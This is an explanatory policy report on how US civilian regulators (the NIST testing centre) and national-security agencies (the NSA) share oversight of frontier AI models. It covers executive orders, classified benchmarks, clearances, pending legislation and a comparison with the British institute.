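# Shared oversight of frontier AI by civilian regulators and national-security agencies

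## What civilian and security agencies each bring to oversight

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that can repair a bank's software can also help an intruder break into it, so governments that want to oversee such models need both civilian regulators and national-security agencies. Civilian regulators know how to test a product, write rules in public and defend a decision in court. Security agencies know what hostile states are trying to do, and they keep most of that knowledge secret. In a hybrid design, civilian and security agencies each hold a defined part of one oversight task.

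### The work of overseeing a model

Oversight starts with testing. Testers give a model tasks that could help someone do harm, such as finding a software flaw or planning the synthesis of a toxin, and grade how far it gets. They often try to measure uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. In the United States, one of the main testers is a small centre in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and took its present name, abbreviated CAISSI, in 2026. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) The centre works by voluntary agreement with developers. Under the agreements that NIST announced in May 2026, it can test models before and after their public release.

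Officials use a threshold to decide which test scores call for extra scrutiny of a model. If they set it too low, they spend their time on harmless models, and if they set it too high, they miss dangerous ones. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), the threshold is secret and applies to a model's cyber abilities.

Officials with legal power over a model's release can then allow it, forbid it, or attach conditions. For instance, they might require that hospitals and utilities get the model some weeks before everyone else, or that certain users not get it at all. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, called the ban chaotic.

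The last part of oversight is follow-up, which is needed because users find new ways to misuse a model after its release and developers keep changing it. Governments easily neglect this part. In September 2026, President Trump asked the leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. By early November, his administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

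### What civilian agencies bring, and what they lack

Civilian regulators usually work in the open. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and writes national standards. US agencies that write binding rules must normally publish a proposal, take comments from anyone and answer the serious ones. NIST follows a similar procedure for nonbinding guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on November 24 and invited comments until February 22. This gives developers and outside scientists a chance to find mistakes in a testing method before officials rely on it.

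Civilian technical staff can also publish what they find. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a test of the chemistry risks posed by AI models, through a partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The centre had earlier published security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Senator Ted Budd pointed out in a letter that businesses could use such findings to avoid unsafe products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

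Civilian regulators are also accountable to courts and legislators. A company that objects to a regulator's decision can usually sue, and the regulator must then show a judge its reasons and evidence. Legislators can question regulators publicly. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, sent the Commerce Secretary a list of questions about the centre's leadership and publications, with a deadline of September 1.

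Civilian agencies mostly lack knowledge of the adversary. A standards institute doesn't collect intelligence, so its staff can test whether a model writes working attack code, but they can't find out on their own whether a foreign intelligence service is already using such code against a particular water company. According to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities and coordinates with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies.

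Civilian procedure is slow, too. The comment period on NIST's draft lasts 90 days, while Executive Order 14409 provides for government access to a model for at most 30 days before the developer shares it with selected partners. An agency could not consult the public on each model in that time, so it has to settle its methods beforehand.

CAISSI has further problems that are specific to it rather than common to civilian agencies. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, ABC News reported. The administration removed one director in April 2026 after four days, and the next resigned in July after three months. Two former officials also said that the centre's officials now informally report to a White House office. This reporting arrangement matters most here because much of the case for a civilian tester rests on its independence.

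### What security agencies bring, and what they lack

Security agencies bring knowledge of how attackers work. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence and code-making agency, monitors foreign hackers and employs hackers of its own. Its staff can judge whether a model's new capability would make a difference to a real attacker or only repeats what attackers already do.

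Security agencies also hold test material that nobody could safely publish. A test on nerve agents, with its answer key, is close to a manual for making them. A list of unrepaired software flaws, used to grade a model's hacking, would be very valuable to a thief. Keeping the questions secret also prevents developers from training a model to pass them. Such tests need guarded rooms and isolated computers, which security agencies have and most civilian offices lack. When the civilian centre agreed in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the plan was to run the tests in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

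Security agencies lack an outside check. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch an error. The objection holds however skilled the NSA's staff are, because skilled people also write bad tests. Developers have a separate complaint, which Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology-policy group, described as "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). Even basic facts can be hard to get. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the government's testing programme.

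Security agencies are also customers for frontier AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes NSPM-11, a June 2026 presidential memorandum that directs them to work with industry so that national-security staff can use the most advanced models. When an agency wants to use a model and also tests it for dangers, those two interests may conflict.

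### Classification, clearances and detailees

Classified information is information the government has formally marked as secret because its release would harm national security. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out the general rules and three levels of classification. An official marks information Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to cause damage, Secret if it could reasonably be expected to cause serious damage, and Top Secret if the expected damage is exceptionally grave. The official must be able to describe the damage, and should leave the information unclassified if there is significant doubt. Officials may not classify information to hide a mistake or spare an agency embarrassment.

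The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. Officials cannot classify a company's model merely because it is dangerous, but they can classify the government's own test of that model. A separate law covers nuclear weapons information. Officials may also classify a collection of harmless items if together they reveal something that no item reveals alone, so a test made up entirely of public questions could still be classified as a set.

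A security clearance is official permission to see classified information. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023), a reader must have shown eligibility to the agency, have signed a promise not to disclose, and need the particular information for a government task. Because of that last condition, known as "need to know", an agency may still refuse information to a regulator with a Top Secret clearance.

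Getting a security clearance takes time because investigators must look into the person's past and other officials must then decide whether the findings are acceptable. In 2026 figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a news site for cleared workers, a Top Secret case took 243 days on average, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives a lower figure of 60 days for investigations of this kind, but it excludes the slowest tenth of cases. About four in five new workers can start on a preliminary decision, though this does not necessarily give them access to classified information. By either measure, a regulator that finds a worrying model cannot hire and clear an expert in time to help with it.

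A civilian regulator can avoid the clearance delay by borrowing someone from another agency who already holds a clearance. *Details with Other Agencies*, in the TTS Handbook, a federal staff manual, defines such a detailee as an employee who works temporarily in another agency. An NSA analyst on detail brings knowledge that the regulator could not quickly hire. But the analyst will return to the NSA, which decides on their promotions, and so may favor the NSA when it disagrees with the regulator.

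### The ladder of participation

Security agencies can have a small part in an oversight task or the whole of it. Their role can take five forms, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Supplying information. The agency passes on what it knows and has no say in the result. Under NSPM-11, for example, security agencies may share information with AI companies to help them protect their data centres.
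2. Being consulted. Another agency must ask for its view but need not follow it. The Treasury had to consult the NSA, among others, when it set up a clearinghouse for software flaws under Executive Order 14409.
3. Having to concur. The decision cannot go ahead without its agreement, which amounts to a veto. A civilian agency that wants to publish something the NSA has classified ordinarily needs NSA officials to declassify it first.
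4. Sitting as a voting member. The agency is one of several that decide together. The Defense Department has a seat, beside the Justice and State Departments and the National Archives, on the panel that hears appeals about classification.
5. Deciding alone. Others may advise, but none can block. The NSA's director decides in this way which models count as "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409.

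Of the third and fourth rungs, voting ranks above a veto, even though a voting member can be outvoted and an agency with a veto cannot. This is because a member helps shape every decision from the start, whereas a veto can only stop one. Each rung describes an agency's role in one task rather than its general standing. An agency can therefore be on more than one rung, as the NSA is on the second and fifth under the same executive order. An agency's real influence can also exceed its formal role. If only one agency has seen the secret evidence, its advice may be very hard to refuse.

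### Expertise, secrecy and accountability

Three measures are enough to compare one design with another.

Expertise helps oversight only if the officials making the decisions receive it in time to use it. They need to understand both the model and the threat. Even a brilliant analyst elsewhere in government can't help them if they never hear from her or receive only a one-line conclusion.

Secrecy is the ability to use sensitive information without leaking it, whether the information belongs to the state or to a company. Hiding more information does not count in a design's favor if that information is harmless.

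Accountability means that somebody outside the deciding agencies, such as a court, legislature or auditor, can find out what they decided and why, and can get a wrong decision changed. The evidence need not be public. A judge who reads it in a closed hearing and can overturn the decision is a stronger check than a newspaper reader who learns of the decision but can't change it.

| Measure | High | Middling | Low |
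|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | The people who decide understand both the model and the threat before the deadline | They understand one, and get the other as conclusions they cannot check | Knowledge of one is missing or arrives too late |
| Secrecy | They can use state and company secrets in full, and only authorised people handle them | They can use some secrets, or only summaries | They can use only public material, or secrets regularly leak |
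| Accountability | A named official gives reasons, and an outside body can see the evidence and change the result | An outside body can do one of these things but not both | No outside body can do either |

A gain on one measure can mean a loss on another. In June 2026, administration officials told the civilian testing centre to pause its public reports on AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause may have improved secrecy by keeping some useful hints from attackers. But Congress and the public lost an easy way to check the centre's work, and outside researchers lost findings they could have corrected or built on, so accountability fell and expertise probably did too. Even Senator Ted Budd, whose office's letter praised the NSA's skills and backed the administration's security aims,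 wanted the reports back. The pause was not total, since Khanna cites an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that the centre and its British counterpart produced in July.

Agencies can sometimes protect secrets without withholding a whole document. The Obama administration's order on classified information requires officials, where practicable, to move secrets into a classified addendum when they make up only a small part of a document, and to leave the rest unclassified. A tester could similarly publish the method and the score and classify only the questions.

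### Seven designs

Governments have arranged the roles of civilian and security agencies in at least seven ways. CAISSI is a civilian testing centre with cleared partners in the security agencies. Under Executive Order 14409, a security agency decides and civilian agencies advise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors and stays apart from weapons work. The Treasury chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), where civilian and security departments together review foreign investments for security risk. The Federal Communications Commission licenses telecommunications companies and takes advice from security agencies on foreign ownership. Science agencies license laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs and toxins, and the FBI vets the people who work in them. The Commerce Department controls exports of goods with both civilian and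 military uses, and the Defense, State and Energy Departments review the licence applications.

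## A civilian testing centre with cleared security partners

The United States has used this design since 2024, first through the AI Safety Institute and then through its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers bring their models to a civilian laboratory, which runs the unclassified tests. Cleared staff at partner security agencies run the classified ones.

### The case for a civilian laboratory

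Supporters expect companies and scientists to cooperate more readily with a civilian laboratory than with a spy agency. An unreleased model is a trade secret, so a developer that hands one over will want to know what else the recipient might do with it. NIST can't fine the developer and has no use for the model in espionage. President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, October 2024), known as NSM-25, reinforced this separation by leaving the institute out of decisions about which models suited the government's own national-security work, so the institute was not also a customer for the models it tested.

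A single civilian contact also saves developers from negotiating with half a dozen agencies. SIIA, a software and information industry trade association, backed the institute for that role. Microsoft called its partnership with the centre necessary for building trust in advanced AI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

Developers have cooperated with the centre. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This is good evidence that companies trust the centre with sensitive material, but weaker evidence that the tests make models safer, because NIST did not say how many evaluations led a developer to change or delay a model.

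Companies work with the military too. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* mentions agreements, made in May 2026, to put eight companies' AI on the Defense Department's classified networks. But a company has much more reason to sell a model to the military than to let the military search it for dangers that might delay its release. The supporters' claim is therefore most plausible for testing.

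They also argue that the laboratory doesn't need to learn every secret itself. An NSA analyst can base a test on real intrusions, run it in a guarded room and tell the laboratory how the model did.

### Building the US version

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to a timeline from NIST (2024). In August 2024 the institute announced its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. On October 24, 2024, President Biden issued NSM-25, which first gave the institute a special claim on the security agencies' help.

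Under NSM-25, the institute became the government's main contact for private AI developers on safety testing. It was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before their release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's ability to act harmfully on its own. The NSA was to develop fast classified tests of whether a model could speed up cyberattacks. The Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, led on nuclear risk, including the unclassified tests.

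The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute had 210 days to draw up a plan for the classified chemical and biological tests, which no agency had been assigned outright. The plan had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development, a real difficulty when officials are checking whether an AI system can help make a pathogen more dangerous.

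Biden also tried to keep the results in one place. Any agency that ran or paid for safety tests had to share the results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute was the main channel for telling the developer. This made the institute close to a lead agency, the body that runs a process and answers for its result. But it could not overrule the NSA or the Energy Department on their own tests.

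The security agencies had 120 days to start building their tests, and the institute had 180 days to test at least two models before their release. All these deadlines fell after Donald Trump took office on January 20, 2025, so an administration that had not written the scheme had to carry it out.

The working body for this was the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* on November 20, 2024. The institute chaired it. The founding members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to jointly develop new tests, assess risks and carry out red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The announcement gave members no vote or veto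 over the institute's conclusions, so their influence came from the experts, equipment and secret information they could supply or withhold.

### What NSPM-11 left in place

The design initially survived the change of president. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI and made it industry's main contact for testing commercial AI. TRAINS kept growing and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. The centre also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

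On June 5, 2026, Trump removed the presidential basis for the arrangement by signing *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The White House called NSM-25 outdated and blamed it for ideological mandates and dependence on single vendors. These complaints are mostly about how the government buys and uses AI. They have little to do with the testing scheme, except perhaps its instruction to test models for discrimination and bias.

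Biden addressed NSM-25 to the Secretary of Commerce, among others, but Trump left the Secretary off the list of recipients of NSPM-11 and gave the Commerce Department no task in it. He instead gave the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships, which could include joint red-teaming, with willing AI companies. The agencies must coordinate their dealings with industry only "when practicable". The Defense Department, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence were also to write standard methods for testing AI used in national security.

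| Task | Under NSM-25 | Under NSPM-11 and other current arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Main contact for developers | The institute, by presidential memorandum | The centre, by direction of the Commerce Secretary |
| Unclassified tests | The institute, except for nuclear risk | The centre, under voluntary agreements |
| Classified cyber tests | The NSA, in coordination with the institute | The NSA, under Executive Order 14409 |
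| Nuclear tests | The Energy Department | The public text of NSPM-11 names no agency |
| Classified chemical and biological tests | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute plan them together | The public text of NSPM-11 names no agency |
| Sharing results with the centre | A duty, within 30 days | The public text of NSPM-11 contains no such duty |

The work may well continue even where the public text names no agency to do it. NSPM-11 does not change the departments' existing legal powers, and nothing in it bars the Energy Department from testing a model for nuclear risk or sharing its findings with the centre. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which may assign some of these tasks.

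However, the centre can no longer cite a presidential instruction when it asks the NSA for a result, as it could before June 2026. It now has to rely mostly on goodwill, agreements between agencies and whatever help the White House gives it. TRAINS is in a similar position, since NIST had presented the taskforce as a way of carrying out NSM-25.

### One model, from agreement to report

The 2026 agreements govern the early steps of a joint evaluation. The later steps were based on the rules in NSM-25, so agencies may now handle them differently.

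The process begins with a voluntary agreement between the developer and the centre, which can't compel a developer to sign. The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing and joint research, and they allow for classified tests, so the parties don't have to negotiate again when the NSA wants to take part.

The developer then gives the centre access to the model, often in a version with reduced safeguards or none. The public version will usually refuse to help with a nerve agent, and testers who see only that refusal learn that the safeguard worked once, but not what the model could do for a user who got round it. The less restricted version would also be the most useful to a thief, so secure handling is especially important at this step. NSM-25 ordered the Energy Department to prepare the legal and technical means of moving companies' models quickly and safely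 into its own facilities.

The centre's staff then run the unclassified tests. They measure the model's cyber and weapons abilities, and whether it can automate the development of other models with the same abilities. Evaluators from other agencies may join in.

The specialist agencies run the classified tests. Under NSM-25, the NSA would examine how the model could be used in cyberattacks, and the Energy Department would test its nuclear knowledge, if necessary against secret weapons data. The department's testers were to try the model roughly as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is extra training that can bring out abilities the original model barely shows, and a state that stole the model could do it too.

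At the end, the agencies send their results to the centre, which reports findings and suggested fixes to the developer. The centre can recommend a stronger safeguard or a later release but can't order either, so the developer decides what to do. Under NSM-25, the institute also had to share results from its early tests with the president's national security adviser.

The timetable is a weak point. NSM-25 gave the Energy Department up to 30 days after receiving a model to complete its first nuclear evaluation, and then gave agencies another 30 days to share finished results. A nuclear finding could reach the institute as late as 60 days after the handover. A developer following the schedule in Executive Order 14409 could have shared the model with selected partners a month before that. Under the secrecy rules, the institute might also receive only the part of a result that the NSA was willing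 to release.

### Money, and the British comparison

The UK AI Security Institute has a similar place in its government. It belongs to a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it also began as an AI Safety Institute in 2023. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they announced that it would work more closely with the security side of government. Its partners were to include the National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It would also study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

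The National Cyber Security Centre is an unusually convenient partner because it is part of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, and also publishes advice for ordinary businesses. The institute can therefore draw on an intelligence agency's knowledge through an office used to dealing with outsiders. The NSA also has an office for work with industry, the AI Security Center, which was to run the cyber tests under NSM-25.

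The two institutes differ much more in funding. A November 2026 Associated Press story published by ABC News puts the British institute's budget at roughly $80 million a year. Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for the American centre for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

A small budget is especially damaging in this design because the centre is supposed to combine its own findings with those of much larger agencies. It needs its own cyber and weapons experts to notice when a partner's test is poor. Without them, it can only pass along what the partner reports. More money would also help the centre keep staff who could earn far more at the companies they test.

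### Moving closer to the White House

The centre has also lacked steady leadership. One director left in April 2026 and another in July, and the head of NIST then also served as the centre's acting director. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

The centre's reporting line was also changing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says that around April Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre. By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The informal reporting arrangement that two former officials described to the Associated Press in November is probably part of the same change.

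Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such posts. The fear is harder to dismiss because the administration has halted the centre's public reports.

Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being near the president. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. This view has some merit, because a $10 million office inside a standards institute can't make the NSA respond, whereas a White House official often can. Kratsios and Cairncross's posts also give them the job of reviewing the security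 agencies' new testing methods under NSPM-11, so they are well placed to spot a gap between the civilian and secret tests and have someone fill it.

The promised money is less certain, because the White House can ask for a larger budget but Congress has to provide it. The possible gain in influence also has a drawback. Developers and scientists cooperate with the centre partly because it is a measurement laboratory with no political stake in the results, and an official who reports to the president's staff will find that harder to claim. In October Trump also named the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, as his AI "czar", to coordinate federal efforts to keep the US lead in AI. A civilian centre whose leaders work in the White House, under a policy that an intelligence chief coordinates, is quite different from the design its supporters defend.

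### What H.R. 9363 would put into law

Presidents and secretaries have created, renamed and redirected the centre without a specific law defining it. H.R. 9363, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. This would be the body's fourth name and would bring back the abbreviation CAISI. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026.

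Lawmakers changed the bill's treatment of classified testing shortly before the vote. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), in a draft dated June 16, called for the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers for "classified and unclassified evaluations". The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated June 22, changed this to "classified or unclassified evaluations, as appropriate". The draft suggests that the centre would do both kinds of test, while the later wording lets it do only one for a given model. That could be sensible for a model with no bearing on classified matters, but it would also allow a future director to leave all the classified work to the NSA, or to make every evaluation classified.

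The committee text also changed who defines the systems that the law covers, and so which models are tested. The draft left this to the centre alone, but the committee text requires it to coordinate with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. "Coordination" is vaguer than consultation or concurrence, and an intelligence chief who objected to a definition might treat the requirement as a power to veto it. The centre would at least have to publish the definition, so developers could read it, unlike the secret threshold that the NSA's director applies under Executive Order 14409.

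Both versions of the bill require the centre's director to consult the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments and the intelligence agencies. Neither requires those agencies to reply, run a test or share a result. The 30-day rule in NSM-25 did require sharing, and the bill's largest gap is that it does not replace that rule. The director would have a seat in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This would help the centre be heard, but it would not make an unwilling agency share its secrets.

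The bill is designed to keep developers willing to take part. The centre would have no power to make or enforce rules. It could not publish information from a company without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. A developer could therefore show the centre a dangerous flaw without handing evidence to a regulator, but a regulator who needed the evidence would have to find it some other way. The centre could publish its own evaluations but would not have to, and the committee text dropped the draft's explicit duty to publish standards.

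The bill would require the Commerce Department, acting through the head of NIST, to appoint a director within three months. This would settle the formal reporting line, although the bill does not forbid staff from also reporting informally to the White House.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year, double the centre's present budget but about a quarter of the British institute's. Obernolte himself called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 technical experts hired under special pay rules. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher budget and promised to work on the figure later. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, and the law creating the centre would expire after five years.

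## A security agency that decides and civilian agencies that advise

Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, 2026, reverses the roles in CAISSI's design. The NSA's director decides which AI models are so capable at hacking that they need special handling, while civilian agencies help build the test and give advice.

### The case for letting the NSA decide

The order's testing scheme deals with one danger, hacking, which the NSA knows better than any civilian agency. If a model finds a flaw in the software that runs a water utility, a civilian tester can confirm that the flaw is real. An NSA analyst may also know that foreign hackers have used it for a year, so the model adds little to the danger, or that no known group can exploit flaws of that kind, so it adds a lot.

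Anthropic's model Claude Mythos made the question urgent in the spring of 2026. It could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software faster than anyone could repair them, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Anthropic held back the public release and gave a preview to about 150 organisations working on cyber defence, so that they could start repairs first. Whoever decides that a model should be held back in this way should know how quickly attackers act.

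Knowing the threshold may help an attacker. If the government's test included breaking into a certain type of industrial controller, a hostile state that read the test would learn that American officials worry about that controller. It could also look for kinds of attack the test leaves out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes the classified benchmark as a shift from public-facing safety discussions towards operational national-security assessment, and such an assessment is hard to carry out in public.

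A single decider can also act faster. The NSA's director can label a model without waiting for a vote or another agency's consent, which matters when a developer plans to release the model within weeks.

This argument is good for hacking, but it doesn't apply to other dangers. The NSA has no special knowledge of toxins or pathogens, for example.

### What the order's clauses do

Section 3 of the order gives the first job jointly to the Treasury, the NSA (for the Defense Department) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (for the Department of Homeland Security). They had 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The order does not name a lead agency. The Congressional Research Service, in a list that puts the lead agency first, has the NSA leading on the benchmark and the Treasury on the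 framework.

The three had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, which acts through NIST. So the department that houses the government's civilian testing centre had only an advisory role in building the government's main test of hacking ability.

Section 3(a) then tells the agencies to determine the threshold at which a model should become a "covered frontier model", but assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. The phrase could mean that the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or does both. The most natural reading is that the director does both, because the order names nobody else to apply the threshold.

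| Task | Who acts | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Building the benchmark and designing the framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, and Commerce through NIST |
| Determining what counts as a covered frontier model | The NSA's director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, other Defense Department officials |
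| Giving the government access to a model | The developer, if it chooses | Nobody |
| Choosing trusted partners | The developer and the government together | The order names no agency |

The order does not require the director to consult NIST or the Treasury before making a determination. The civilian centre's views may still reach the director through Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, who have been helping to manage the centre and hold the two White House posts on the order's consultation list.

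Under the framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to protections for the developer's secrets and intellectual property, and help officials select trusted partners, who get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models where appropriate.

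The 30-day period comes before the model's release to these partners, although many news reports describe it as a review before public release. The order sets no deadline for public release. Just Security, an online law journal, points out that the government and a developer could keep a model among themselves and a few partners indefinitely. It is also unclear whether the government's own access ends after 30 days.

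Section 3(c) says that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This limit applies only to Section 3, so other laws still apply, including those on export control. A later clause preserves departments' existing legal powers. The order also says it gives nobody a right to sue.

In the post that Breaking Defense quoted, Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute argued that a developer "can decline the program" but "can't decline the label". He is right about the text, which does not limit the NSA to models that developers submit and requires it to share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". In practice, though, the NSA will usually need a developer's help to test a model before release. It can most easily impose the label once a model is public, when defenders can no longer get early access.

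### From 90 days to 30

In May, Trump almost signed a version with a longer review. The draft would have given the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* (2026). *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony, but a few last-minute calls stopped the order. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of it and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

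The rest changed little. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the final text nearly identical to the leaked draft, which had also disclaimed any mandatory authority. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports one small addition, a requirement that the Commerce Secretary work through NIST's director. This gives the government's measurement experts a formal but modest place in the consultation.

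David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases. But Gizmodo reported that Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged Trump to sign the draft and called for more oversight of potentially dangerous models.

The Brennan Center doubts that 30 days is long enough. Government testers and a developer may disagree about how serious a flaw is or how to fix it, and even when they agree, the fix takes time. The order does not specify who then decides whether the model is safe to release. Because the scheme is voluntary, the developer presumably does, unless officials turn to some other law. Sacks's point about convenience doesn't answer this objection, because a review that fits into a company's existing schedule may well find a problem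 too late to fix on that schedule.

### A framework that only some companies have seen

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the agencies completed the framework by its August 1 deadline. On August 4, officials went through it with AI companies at the White House. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials did not plan to publish it.

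Outsiders know about the framework only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define the last two criteria. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limited access for employees and detailed logs of who used it. Various officials would take part, with no single office in charge. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage is more realistic because the model is close to what the public will use, but it leaves the developer less time to make changes.

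In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) takes the limit on employees to mean that a company's staff might lose some access to their model during the review. If so, the framework covers the risk of a company using a powerful model internally before its release, which many earlier proposals overlooked.

The reported definition departs from the order in two ways. The order covers only cyber capabilities, while "national-security risks" could include biological weapons, where there is much less reason for the NSA to decide. The definition also excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while the order does not. This exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds, because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after its release and users can remove its safeguards. It also covers the Chinese models that worry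 Washington most, though their developers were unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review. According to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), officials told companies that they were considering an extension to open-weight models.

The government has not published a list of participants. An article reposted by the AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part, and Nolan reports that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Smaller developers have less information about it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer because they know too little about the scheme. Some makers of open-weight models also fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

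The argument for a secret benchmark does not justify withholding the whole framework. An attacker could use the test questions, but would gain little from the rules on nondisclosure or the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The order classifies only the benchmarking process and leaves officials free to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy institute, called the decision not to publish it "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Representative Lori Trahan argues more broadly that oversight of frontier AI belongs in an agency that the public can see and question. She co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would put this oversight under civilian leadership.

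Secrecy about partners is especially risky because early access to a frontier model is valuable. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, describes a hypothetical president who grants early access to one political party before an election and withholds it from the other. The institute has no evidence that this has happened, but without published criteria, outsiders could not easily tell.

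### How voluntary the scheme is

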